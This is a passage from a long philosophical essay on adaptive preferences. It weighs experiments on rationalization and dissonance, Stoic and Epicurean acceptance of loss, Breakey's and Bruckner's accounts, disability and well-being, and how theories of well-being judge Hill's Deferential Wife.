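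### Underestimating the grapes

If people think less of something because it seems out of reach, they may be wrong about how much they would enjoy it. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested this in six experiments with 1,304 people in the United States and Norway, summarised in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020). In most of the experiments, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and received randomly assigned good or poor feedback. Those given poor feedback expected less happiness from a top score on the real test than those given good feedback did. Then the researchers gave everyone a top score, and both groups were equally happy.

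An early failure lowered people's forecasts of their enjoyment but not the enjoyment itself. They were more like Aesop's fox, who misjudges the grapes, than a fox who has lost his taste for them. They also tended to deny that the test said much about them or mattered for their future, which the researchers interpret as self-protection. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. The last experiment found the same effect on predictions of pride and gratitude. Two of the six experiments were replications that the team had registered in advance, so this result is better supported than most of the others.

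A top score on a cognitive test is a small prize, and poor feedback makes it look unlikely without ruling it out. The result still matters for larger losses, because people discovered that their forecasts were too low by getting the top score and enjoying it. When an option is closed for good, nobody can test a forecast this way, so one that is too low can last indefinitely. A person in that position could be mistaken when she sincerely tells a surveyor that she isn't missing much.

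### Is cognitive dissonance the cause?

Like Elster, the psychologists who study rationalization drew on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory also covers clashes between what people think and what they do, and researchers most often test it by getting people to argue against their own opinion. For example, a researcher has students write in favour of higher tuition fees, reminding some that they are free to refuse and simply telling the others to write. Students who felt free can't blame the researcher for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and come to favour higher fees more than the others do.

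*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this prediction so far. Its design is based on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten students in each group. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and 3,822 remained in the main analysis after exclusions. A third group wrote about other university policies and so had no reason to feel inconsistent.

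| What students did | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the first two groups was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Arguing for the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about something else did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they remained strongly opposed.

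That last difference offers the theory some support, because Festinger's original idea was about inconsistency and didn't mention free choice as a requirement. Students who argued against their own view also reported more discomfort and conflict. But among those who had felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking up good arguments.

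Critics replied that the test was unfair. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they too might have experienced dissonance and changed their minds. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept this possibility but answer that nine earlier studies reported even more freedom in the equivalent group, and researchers took those studies as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation. A student who detests higher fees may both feel less free when arguing for them and be harder to persuade.

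They claim only to have failed to reproduce one of dissonance theory's main experiments, not to have refuted the theory. They also worry that the theory is becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that people relieved their discomfort in some way that nobody measured. That worry seems justified. But the failure weakens the case for sour grapes only indirectly, because the students wrote an essay they disagreed with and no one closed an option to them.

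Another classic experiment comes closer to closing an option, because people in it give something up. Ten years before he proposed the theory of reactance, Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. Typically, people rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this can happen even if nobody's liking has changed. Suppose a woman likes one poster slightly more than another and would on average rate them 6 and 5 out of 10. Her ratings vary a little, and on Monday she happens to give both 5.5. The researcher concludes that she likes them equally and asks her to choose, and she takes the one she likes more. On Tuesday she rates them 6 and 5. Choosing seems to have moved her ratings a full point apart, although she likes each poster exactly as much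 as before.

Researchers can measure this illusion by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have caused any change between the two ratings, so a real effect of choosing must exceed that change. Another design keeps people's tastes from influencing the choice. *Rationalization is rational* (2022) mentions an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that they had made a choice subliminally. If people come to prefer what they only think they chose, their earlier liking can't explain it. In the photography experiment, both groups of students had chosen their prints, so any illusion should have affected both equally, and the groups differed only in whether they could swap.

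*Rationalization is rational* also gives a kinder account of the process. People are often unsure what they value, and they can learn something about it by watching what they do. That may be true of someone who keeps reaching for the same poster, but someone with only one option left would probably learn less from taking it.

### Has anyone repeated the Laurin experiments?

The problems in dissonance research are a reason to re-examine other small experiments from the same period. Vaidis and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical effect in social psychology is about 0.43 standard deviations. A researcher who compares two groups of 25 people, as in the speed-limit experiment, will detect an effect of that size only about three times in ten. When she does, she will probably overestimate it, because only a large difference is statistically significant in groups that small.

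Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. In the closest later test, Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues told 109 students at the University of Salzburg about a scheme for improving the campus through chores such as collecting rubbish. Some students read that taking part was voluntary, some that it was compulsory for a six-month trial, and some that it was simply compulsory. The results don't fit the idea that people rationalize what is settled and resist what is provisional, which predicts that the last group would rate the chores highest and the trial group lowest. Before rating the chores, the students watched a film about ocean pollution. Among those who had to imagine how a fisherman in the polluted region felt, neither kind of compulsion significantly affected the ratings. Among those who had to imagine being fishermen there themselves, the trial group rated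 the chores highest, significantly above the voluntary group.

Ratings also depended on how much students cared about the environment. Those who cared a lot rated the chores more highly when they were compulsory, and those who cared little rated them lower, even when there was no trial period. The second result is the opposite of what the 2012 account predicts for a settled rule. These results are weak evidence, because the film may have affected the ratings, the groups were small, and having to do a chore is not quite like losing an option.

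*Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) discusses a theory that people put more effort into recovering a freedom as it becomes harder to recover, but give up once recovery looks impossible. This would explain why a partial restriction, such as an age limit on a video game, can make the game more attractive, while a complete ban might not. The paper cites the 2012 experiments as evidence that reactance fades once a restriction is in place. The idea is plausible, but the evidence that people switch from resisting a restriction to accepting it when it becomes certain still comes largely from one team's experiments with 334 people.

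### From days to decades

There is more evidence for the broader claim that people think better of an outcome once it is likely or in place. Randomized experiments and a preregistered survey have found this effect with elections, tuition fees and real laws. The claim that people underestimate what seems out of reach is also well supported, at least for test scores. Neither claim depends on cognitive dissonance being the cause.

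None of these experiments permanently closed an important option. Only the photography students certainly lost something for good, and that was a photographic print. In the other experiments, an option became less likely or temporarily harder to use, and people gave their answers within minutes or, at most, weeks. Researchers would not be allowed to take away an important right, such as the vote, from randomly chosen people to study how they felt about it decades later.

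Small, quick changes might grow with time. A person who thinks slightly less of an option each year, and never meets anyone who has it, could end up not wanting it at all. But the effect might just as easily help people through the first shock and then wear off. The longer records suggest that adaptation is incomplete. Germans who fell into poverty were still less satisfied years later, and people who had lived with a colostomy would still give up months of life to be rid of it. But those losses hurt daily, and losing a share in government may not. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about the later generations of the settled world, because every participant began with the option that was then put in doubt.

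The experiments bear on when to ask people what they want. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a change overestimate the opposition that will remain once it takes effect. It could equally be that polls taken afterwards overestimate approval. If the 2012 experiments are also right, people overvalue a freedom while they are still fighting its restriction and undervalue it once they have lost. A government could therefore get a favourable answer by waiting to ask until the matter was settled.

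## When is it wise to stop wanting what one cannot have?

Accepting a settled loss may be best for the person who suffered it, even if it also makes life easier for whoever imposed it. La Fontaine hinted at this when he asked whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. The Stoics and the Epicureans made this idea central to their ethics.

### The ancient case for acceptance

Both schools started from the observation that people are happier when they have what they want. Someone who wants a thing she can't get must either stay frustrated or stop wanting it, so she should try to stop if she cares about her happiness. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, warned that anyone who desires what is outside his control "must necessarily be disappointed".

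According to Breakey, these writers describe several ways that wanting something can harm a person, and disappointment is only the most obvious. A person whose happiness depends on luck or on someone else's favour is anxious even before she knows the outcome. Wanting can also be unpleasant in itself, like an itch, as Epicurus thought some wants are. And a hopeless pursuit uses up time and effort that she needs for her other desires. Someone who manages to stop wanting what she can't have escapes all of this, and may gain what Epicurus called tranquillity, the pleasure of being untroubled.

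Neither school told people to give up everything difficult. Epicurus thought a person's wants could grow when her circumstances improved, and he regarded some desires, such as the desire for food, as natural and necessary. The Stoics compared living well to archery. An archer does all he can to hit the target, but he counts himself successful if he has shot well, since he can't control the wind. A doctor could likewise spend her life fighting a disease she will probably never cure, and not be wretched when she fails.

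Strict Stoics, though, held that only good character makes a life good, and that health and wealth are merely things to prefer when one can get them. This makes it possible to accept any circumstances, which should make us suspicious, because a slave owner could welcome the doctrine. The Epicurean version is easier to defend, because an Epicurean can say that a starving man needs food and that no adjustment of his desires will make him tranquil without it.

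### Breakey's five kinds of change

Breakey thinks critics of adaptive preferences have confused several changes that should be judged differently. Suppose an orchestra turns down a violinist at the last audition she will ever get. She might react in several ways.

| Kind of change | What the violinist thinks | What has happened to her desire |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | "It is vain of me to want this." | She still has it but resists it |
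| Resignation | "What I want makes no difference to anything." | She still has it but no longer acts on it |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting this only made me unhappy, and I would rather teach." | It has gone |
| Sour grapes | "No serious musician would want to play there." | A belief with no evidence behind it has replaced it |
| Emotional besmirching | "The thought of that place disgusts me." | She still has it underneath the disgust |

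Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the period in which the Stoics and Epicureans first taught. It is the only kind of adaptation in which the violinist has really stopped wanting the job while keeping a fair opinion of it.

Breakey introduced emotional besmirching to explain Elster's cases. Elster had described people who disparaged what they had lost, gave up more than they needed to, and quickly wanted the thing again when it came back within reach. We would expect all of this if the violinist has merely got into the habit of dwelling on the orchestra's faults. Her disgust can go beyond what her peace of mind requires, and she can easily drop it if the orchestra calls. The explanation is neat, but Breakey has no more experimental evidence for it than Elster had for his.

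Hellenistic adaptation needn't be deliberate. The violinist must be aware on some level that she is failing, be unhappy about it and have no reason to expect better. She might then train herself out of the desire, as a Stoic would, or find a year later that she no longer minds. The category is therefore much broader than Elster's character planning and includes some changes that Elster would have distrusted. It is also easier to defend than to apply, because Breakey has sorted the false beliefs and the disgust into other categories, while an actual violinist may go through all five states in a month.

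### Happiness, value and autonomy

Breakey makes the ancient argument that people are happier when they stop wanting what they cannot have. He adds that people who adapt need not lose sight of what is objectively worth having. Any plausible list of human goods has to suit human capacities, which is why it doesn't include flying, and people who give up impossible wishes bring their desires closer to such a list. Frustration can also prompt them to ask whether a goal was worth the sacrifices it required.

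He also suggests that when people fail to adapt to lacking something, they may need it. People who are powerless in most of their lives tend to become helpless and unhappy instead of losing the wish for control, which may be a sign that they need some control over their lives. But people can adapt to lacking something they need. The women near Mahabubnagar had got used to dirty water and still needed clean water.

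Breakey also disputes Elster's view that few people who adapt are autonomous. A jilted man who tells himself to get over it and burns the photographs has nothing like a Stoic's training, but he too is shaping his own ends. And people who want only what they can get for themselves are harder to control. Epictetus wrote that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. A clerk who no longer wants promotion needn't flatter his manager. This is partly true, but people can also be controlled in ways that don't depend on what they want. Even if a prisoner wants nothing his guards could bribe him with, they still decide whether he leaves.

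Even a preference that someone did not form autonomously may deserve respect. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and anyone who stopped her playing because of what her parents did would harm her a second time.

### Consent and other people's opportunities

Still, Breakey doesn't think a government should distribute opportunities according to adapted preferences. A person's reasons for adapting depend on her own circumstances. In a country that makes working life miserable for women, a woman may sensibly come to prefer staying at home, and others should respect that preference when she gives or withholds consent to what happens to her. But her preference is no reason to limit what her daughter can do, because her daughter may live in different circumstances. If the mother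 concludes that paid work is wrong for all women, whatever the conditions, she makes the same mistake as the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Breakey also concludes that laws should be stable. People come to want what they expect to have, just as they stop wanting what they don't expect to have, so a government that suddenly changes the rules will frustrate desires that people had good reason to form. He takes this argument from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wanted the law to protect settled expectations. It is a good reason for governments to be predictable. But a landowner who expected to keep his serfs had also adapted his desires to the law, and his disappointment can't count for much against their freedom.

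### Would she endorse it?

Part of Breakey's defence comes from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. By Bruckner's test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how she acquired it. The violinist may have come to prefer teaching without noticing, but she can keep that preference autonomously if she would be glad of it once she thought about it. The fox does badly on this test if he would admit, after a moment's reflection, that he has never tasted the grapes.

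Breakey infers that people would endorse most Hellenistic adaptations, because nearly everyone wants to be happy and these preferences make them happier. He allows for exceptions when the preference conflicts with another commitment or rests on a mistake. Epictetus described girls who set their hopes on adorning themselves because men flattered them from the age of fourteen. Breakey thinks they might not endorse this preference if they knew what other chances of happiness they had and how briefly this one was likely to last.

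A harder case is someone whose standards have adapted too. Suppose a town keeps girls out of school, and a girl who grows up there comes not to want an education. She also comes to believe that a good woman asks for little, partly because this belief makes her life easier to bear. Years later she examines her lack of interest in education and approves of it as properly modest, so she passes the test. But being kept out of school helped produce both her preference and the standard by which she judges it, so her approval shows only that the preference fits the standard.

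More information might not change her mind. If she learns that educated women earn more and travel further, she may take this as further proof that education makes women greedy. Bruckner admits that his idea of reflection needs more work, and he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He could instead require that her standards not come from the same restriction as her preference. That would exclude this woman, but it would bring back the question of origins he wanted to avoid. She would also need further standards to examine the ones she has.

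Bruckner's test seems best suited to finding inner conflict. If someone would disown a preference on reflection, that is a strong reason to doubt it. If she would endorse it, others should be slow to call her irrational, but she may still be missing something good.

### What happens to people who let go?

If the ancient argument is right, people who can let go of unreachable goals should be happier than people who can't. In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 235 studies on how people respond when they have trouble reaching a goal. They looked separately at letting a goal go, taking up a new one, and being flexible about goals in general. The studies mostly used questionnaires that ask people how they usually respond. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect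 one.

| | Well-being, such as life satisfaction | Distress, such as depression or anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Letting goals go | −0.03 (no clear link) | −0.12 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Being flexible about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 |

A correlation of −0.12 is small. Among people who let go more readily than average, roughly 54 in 100 have less distress than the typical person, compared with 50 by chance. These people were not noticeably more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction was linked to finding something new to pursue. Among people who do this more readily than average, about 58 in 100 are more satisfied than the typical person. So there is some support for the claim that giving up a hopeless desire brings relief, but little for the idea that relief is enough for happiness.

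Most of these studies also don't show what causes what. Optimists take up new goals more readily, and they might have been happier anyway. Only about a third of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment. When Riddell and colleagues looked at these alone, the correlation between letting go and distress was still −0.12, and that between new goals and well-being was 0.29. But they rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because results varied widely between studies and researchers may not have published disappointing results.

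Some findings, however, link letting go to lower well-being. *Goal adjustment capacities and health*, another meta-analysis, found that among people at risk of depression, those who let go more readily had very slightly more symptoms. In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, people who scored higher on letting go had lower self-esteem and fewer positive feelings.

Breakey's distinction between adaptation and resignation may explain part of this. Someone who stops trying but still wants the goal may say that she lets go of goals, and Riddell and colleagues report that leading theories expect this combination to make people worse off. The questionnaires may also predict behavior poorly. In *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients*, patients who scored higher on letting go soon after diagnosis used slightly fewer strategies for adjusting their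 goals during treatment.

In a statement from Curtin University, Hugh Riddell says the next step for researchers is to find out when a goal is worth holding on to.

### Disability as the hard case

Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*. In a 2023 review of the research, the philosopher Avram Hiller found that in most studies disabled people rate their lives somewhat lower than non-disabled people do, and that people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. This contradicts some disability scholars, who say the two groups' ratings are about the same. Discrimination doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. But Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives.

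Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, opposed using the idea to dismiss disabled people as content only because they have lowered their expectations, as the fox did. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if the person has come to prefer something worse. So anyone who dismisses a deaf woman's satisfaction as adaptive must first know that being deaf is worse than hearing. Whether it is worse is the point in dispute, and her testimony is part of the evidence. Discounting her testimony by assuming that deafness is worse begs the question.

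Barnes proposed that we distrust preferences that arise from social wrongs, such as a battered wife's wish to stay with her husband, and trust those about features of the person herself. A gay man in a hostile country might have an easier life if he were straight, yet we don't assume he is deceiving himself when he says he is glad to be gay. Barnes thinks we should treat a disabled person's attitude to her disability the same way.

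In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon replies that people can lack central capabilities without anyone having wronged them. She separates impairments that disable people because of how their society is arranged, such as deafness, from those that would disable people in any society with our technology, such as chronic pain. In a town where everyone signs, a deaf woman can work, vote and make friends, so her satisfaction with being deaf is no reason to distrust her, but someone in constant pain lacks something important wherever he lives. Barnes herself accepted, in a later reply to critics, that poor health is not as good as vibrant health.

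Begon concludes from her distinction that if a society removed every other disadvantage of being deaf, deaf people would not be entitled to a cure, just as ugly people are not entitled to beauty. Many deaf people would agree with her, but she admits that others would object.

Begon thinks that critics of the capability approach confuse two meanings of "adaptive". A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, or a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may understand her own interests well, but her willingness is no evidence that widows are entitled to less food. A government can therefore set her preference aside when it distributes food, without calling her irrational. Begon would set aside any preference that a person formed without having had the relevant capability. Unlike Nussbaum, she doesn't require people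 to value the capability, only to have had it before they reject it.

Barnes's charge of begging the question still stands against a sceptic whose only evidence is that a disabled person is content. But sometimes there is other evidence, which may come from disabled people themselves. Many dialysis patients would trade years of life for working kidneys, so a researcher who concludes that kidney failure is a serious loss is relying on the patients' own judgment. If most deaf people said they wouldn't give up anything to be able to hear, the same method would support Barnes. Their answers wouldn't be conclusive, since people born deaf have to imagine hearing, but hearing people's views of deafness have the same limitation.

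Other testimony describes people's activities more than their contentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and in 1990 described running her own therapy practice, travelling, making art by mouth, and taking a blender out to dinner so that she could eat lobster with friends. Low expectations might explain why someone in her position is cheerful, but not how she runs a therapy practice.

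Accounts like hers suggest that people can often reach the same goods by different routes. A blind woman who loves music may have as much beauty in her life as a sighted woman who also loves painting. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that a person who had every disability at once would surely be worse off, and infers that each disability must be bad by itself. But the harm may begin only when few routes are left. Even so, the blind woman has fewer alternatives, and if she lost her hearing too, she would find it much harder than the sighted woman would to replace what music gave her.

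### What separates wise acceptance from unwise

Dale Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if such preferences are a problem, it isn't because they are adaptive. The cases so far suggest he is right, and that the kind of limit a person has accepted, what she has instead, and what she believes matter more.

Accepting a limit can be wise whether the limit is natural or other people imposed it. A man who lost his leg to cancer and a man who lost his to a landmine have the same reason to stop longing to run marathons. The second man also has a complaint against whoever laid the mine, and he still has it after he has made peace with his loss. Whoever imposed a limit therefore can't use the victim's acceptance as an excuse.

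It also matters whether anyone could remove the limit. The women near Mahabubnagar made progress by demanding clean water, and a philosopher who had taught them not to mind going without it would have harmed them. Epictetus's advice applies only to what is out of our control, and what we can control changes over time. Begon notes that people in the sixteenth century could not reasonably expect modern standards of health, whereas a widow in twentieth-century India was entitled to them even if she was no sicker than her ancestors.

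Acceptance is also better when other goods replace the lost one. The violinist who discovers that she likes teaching has gained something that a violinist who merely stops hoping has not, and research on goals supports this. But some goods, such as food for a hungry family, have no substitute.

Finally, acceptance may rest on a false belief. The violinist might give up needlessly because she thinks no orchestra hires anyone over forty, when several do. People can't always detect such errors by themselves. Participants in the experiments with test scores discovered theirs only by succeeding.

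These conditions can conflict. Suppose a country bars women from practising medicine. Mina badly wanted to be a doctor, but by the age of fifty she no longer does. She has close friends, a garden she is proud of, and grandchildren whom she teaches to read. She believes, correctly, that she would have been a good doctor, that the ban is unjust, and that she can't change it by herself. She has found other goods and has no illusions, which counts in favour of her acceptance. But her acceptance is harder to defend because other people imposed the ban and could lift it. A hundred thousand women who still wanted to be doctors might force the government to end it.

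For Mina alone, it seems wise to have stopped wanting to be a doctor. If she had gone on longing for it, she would have been unhappy and the ban would still be there. But every woman in her position can reason in the same way, and if they all do, few will be left to demand a change. Breakey's limit on the political use of adapted preferences helps only a little, because although it means the government should not count Mina's contentment as a reason for keeping the ban, the government may ignore it. Mina could still campaign for her granddaughters without wanting the career for herself, as a good Stoic might, but she would probably campaign harder if she still wanted it.

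## Is a contented person with few options badly off?

Mina gave up wanting to be a doctor, but she kept her friends, her garden and her opinions. In a 1973 essay on servility, the American moral philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman who has hardly any wishes of her own. His Deferential Wife gladly puts her husband's wishes first. In the passage that *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, she buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job, "counting her own friendships and geographical preferences insignificant by comparison". He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. When she does form interests of her own, she thinks his are more important.

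Hill also made the deferential wife hard to pity. She agrees that women are as able as men, takes pride in serving her family well, and says nobody is trampling on her rights.

Hill himself asked what is morally wrong with servility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes three answers. Hill thought the wife is confused about her rights and so fails to see her own moral status. Marilyn Friedman objected that she carries out her husband's wishes without checking them against her own principles, which could make her an accomplice to any wrong he does. Marcia Baron objected that she never examines her reasons for deferring. All three could be right even if her life goes well for her, just as a man who cheats on his taxes does wrong but may be better off for it.

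Suppose a woman lives in a town where colleges and most employers turn women away. She is cheerful, her husband is kind, and they have enough money. If the town had treated girls like boys, she would have become a land surveyor and married someone who took turns with her choosing where to live. She may be less well off than she would have been in that life without being badly off, in the sense of falling below a decent minimum, just as a runner who comes second when she could have won hasn't done badly.

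### How she feels

According to hedonism, the wife is doing well, because her life contains much more pleasure than pain. It makes no difference where her cheerfulness comes from. If surveying would have made her no happier, she has lost nothing.

A hedonist can still find fault with parts of a contented life with few options. Virginia Woolf mocked a Victorian ideal of the self-sacrificing housewife who always took the leg when there was chicken and sat in the draught when there was one. Sitting in a draught is uncomfortable even for someone who does it willingly. The wife's happiness also depends on one man. If he dies or leaves, she will have no income and few interests to fall back on, so a hedonist might advise a young woman against this life as too risky. But if the husband stays kind and lives to ninety, that harm never happens and the hedonist has no further objection.

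One objection to hedonism is that it gives people's attachments no weight beyond the pleasure they bring. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a man who loves his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and who would have a very happy life with them. A pill would make him lose these attachments but raise his lifetime well-being, as measured by his own attitudes and feelings. A hedonist must say that the pill is good for him if it gives him more pleasure. By the same reasoning, a man who secretly gave his wife a pill that turned her from a happy surveyor into a slightly happier Deferential Wife would have benefited her.

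### Whether she gets what she wants

The simplest desire-satisfaction theory counts whatever desires a person actually has. By this theory, the wife is also well off, because she wants her husband's wishes to prevail and they do. Unlike a hedonist, a desire theorist would say that she was worse off, without knowing it, if he secretly hated her dinners.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only attraction matters for well-being. A wife who irons shirts only to avoid a row gets no benefit from the ironed shirts themselves. A desire theorist can therefore say that many obedient wives are worse off than their behaviour suggests. But the wife in Hill's example is glad to serve, so the distinction doesn't change the théory's verdict on her.

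Heathwood's distinction poses a problem for Baber's defence of utilitarianism. Baber held that Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, is badly off because she would choose a better job if she could get one. But if Jayamma feels no attraction to a better job, her readiness to take one doesn't by itself make her worse off without it.

The verdict on the wife also depends on whether the theory counts the proportion of desires satisfied or the total number. Suppose she has 10 desires and satisfies all of them, while as a surveyor she would have had 50 and satisfied 40. She is better off as she is if the proportion matters, by 100 per cent to 80, but she would have been better off as a surveyor if the total matters, by 40 to 10. She would still be ahead as a surveyor after subtracting the 10 desires she failed to satisfy.

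Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that counting totals has a strange consequence, although it seems a good way to explain what she is missing. In his example, someone offers to addict you to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake each morning with a strong desire for a dose, and a free one would always be by the bed. You would satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet it is hard to believe that your life would be better for it. Counting proportions has the same problem. If the drug gave the surveyor 1,000 more desires and she satisfied them all, her proportion would rise from 80 per cent to about 99 per cent. Counting proportions also implies that the town helped the wife by teaching her to want so little.

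### What she would want if she knew more

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. The wife may not know what surveyors do all day, or how often widows in her town end up penniless. If learning these things would make her want a career, then on this view she is less well off than she could be.

Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that this remedy is too weak. The usual tests require that a person be fully informed and free of psychoses, and a slavish desire can pass both. The wife in Hill's example already accepts that women are as able as men. If she learns what surveyors earn, she may think surveying would be a fine job for her son. She ranks her own interests below her husband's, and she can learn any number of facts without changing that ranking.

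Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant. She argues that an agent who appreciates her equal worth would find it irrational to adopt deformed desires because of their typical features. According to her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically form these desires in response to unjust conditions, satisfying them mainly benefits a system of domination, and they usually involve deception about what the person really wants or what is good for her.

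With this condition added, the wife is worse off than she could be, because she lacks what she would want if she saw herself as her husband's equal. The condition fits her case, since Hill says she considers her interests less important than her husband's. Its implications for other people who serve are less clear. A nun may obey her abbess while believing that God values them equally, and a butler may take pride in his work without thinking himself an inferior person.

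The drawback of requiring people to recognise their equal worth is that the theory no longer relies on desires and facts alone. If a woman sincerely denies that she matters as much as her husband, a theorist who corrects her is correcting her values. Superson could answer that reason requires people to recognise their equal worth, so this recognition belongs in the test on the same grounds as freedom from psychosis. But someone who doesn't already believe in equal worth is unlikely to accept that answer.

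Different surroundings might change the wife's desires more than any amount of information. *Radical Feminism and the Politics of Desire* (O'Shea, 2025) revives the radical feminist idea that social conditions shape romantic and sexual attraction, and that people's desires might change radically outside oppressive environments. The wife might well want other things after a year in a town where women run the land registry. But she would then be adapting to the new town, so the change wouldn't by itself show which of her desires to trust.

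*Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) rejects the whole strategy. It accepts that a person's well-being depends on her own attitudes, but argues against erasing or replacing adapted attitudes by appealing to autonomy or any other ideal condition. One reason to agree comes from the wife's love for a particular man and a particular house. If only her idealised desires count, a happy evening at home does her good only if an idealised version of her would want it too, and that version might never have married him.

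Some theorists avoid this problem by asking what the wife's informed self would want for her as she actually is, with her marriage and lack of training. That seems more sensible, but the answer may disappoint a critic of the marriage, because if the wife is fifty, her informed self might advise her to stay in it.

### Whether her happiness is her own

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to answer Sen's worry about the contentment of deprived people while keeping happiness central to well-being. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he understands happiness mainly as a person's satisfaction with her life and argues that it amounts to well-being only when it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. The wife's satisfaction is informed if it would survive learning the facts that matter to it. It would not be informed if, for example, her husband were hiding gambling debts that would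 horrify her. Her satisfaction is autonomous if her standards are really her own. Sumner distrusts satisfaction that results from indoctrination or from training people to play a set role.

The wife probably passes the test of information, so the verdict depends on whether she is autonomous, which philosophers dispute. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports Andrea Westlund's observation that the wife seems to do this, since she has no mixed feelings about her role. Susan Babbitt replies that "habitual servility" defines the wife's sense of self so thoroughly that she doesn't have the kind of self that could be autonomous.

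Westlund's own test is whether a person is ready to answer criticism of her commitments with reasons. The wife fails because she can't give good reasons for ranking her husband's preferences above hers. A convinced anti-feminist who defers just as much may pass, because she answers critics by citing the Bible and takes their objections seriously. Combined with Sumner's theory, this test implies that two equally contented women with the same daily lives can differ in well-being because one is better at defending how she lives. It seems odd for well-being to depend so much on a willingness to argue.

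Other philosophers hold that a person can't be autonomous unless her society gives her good enough options. On this view, the wife isn't autonomous, because her town gives her very few. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that this view makes oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, and so justifies paternalism toward them. She adds that paternalistic rules can reinforce the idea that oppressed people are poor judges of their own interests. If officials ban a beauty treatment to free women from pressure, they may strengthen the view that women need someone else to decide for them.

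Sumner also has to explain what inauthentic happiness is worth. If it is worth nothing, a cheerful wife who fails the test of autonomy is no better off than a miserable one with the same upbringing, which is very hard to believe. A milder reading is more plausible. Sumner thinks others should accept a person's own assessment of her life unless they have evidence that it isn't authentic. Such evidence would be a reason to stop relying on the wife's assessment but wouldn't show that her life goes badly.

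Governments that measure life satisfaction face a similar problem. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) considers what happens if institutions shape people's aspirations as well as their circumstances. If the wife's town opened its colleges, the next generation of women might achieve more but report less satisfaction, because they would compare themselves with engineers instead of their mothers.

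### What she lacks

An objective-list theorist will usually say that the wife is less well off than she could be. She has pleasure, love and a family, but little autonomy, no achievement outside the home and fewer friends than before the move. It is harder to say whether she is badly off, because that depends on how the goods combine. If one good can make up for another, a loving family may compensate for much of what she lacks. If a decent life requires some minimum of each good, much as Nussbaum thinks a just society must secure a minimum of each capability on her list, then a serious lack of any one of them is enough to make her badly off.

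Perfectionist theories of well-being are usually harsher. In the version that Terlazzo discusses, a good life consists in developing the properties that make us human to a high degree. One of these is plausibly practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life, which the wife scarcely uses. She uses a lot of judgement and skill to run a house and keep difficult guests happy, but she applies them to goals that someone else has chosen. A perfectionist would have to explain why that makes her skill so much less valuable.

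Both theories can say that a person would benefit from something she does not enjoy. Suppose the town opens a college and the wife attends for a year because her husband suggests it. She learns some geology but is bored throughout. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good must say that the year did her at least some good. Some philosophers prefer a mixed theory, on which such goods benefit people only if they also enjoy them. On that view, the year at college did the wife no good, but she may still have missed out on surveying, which she would have enjoyed.

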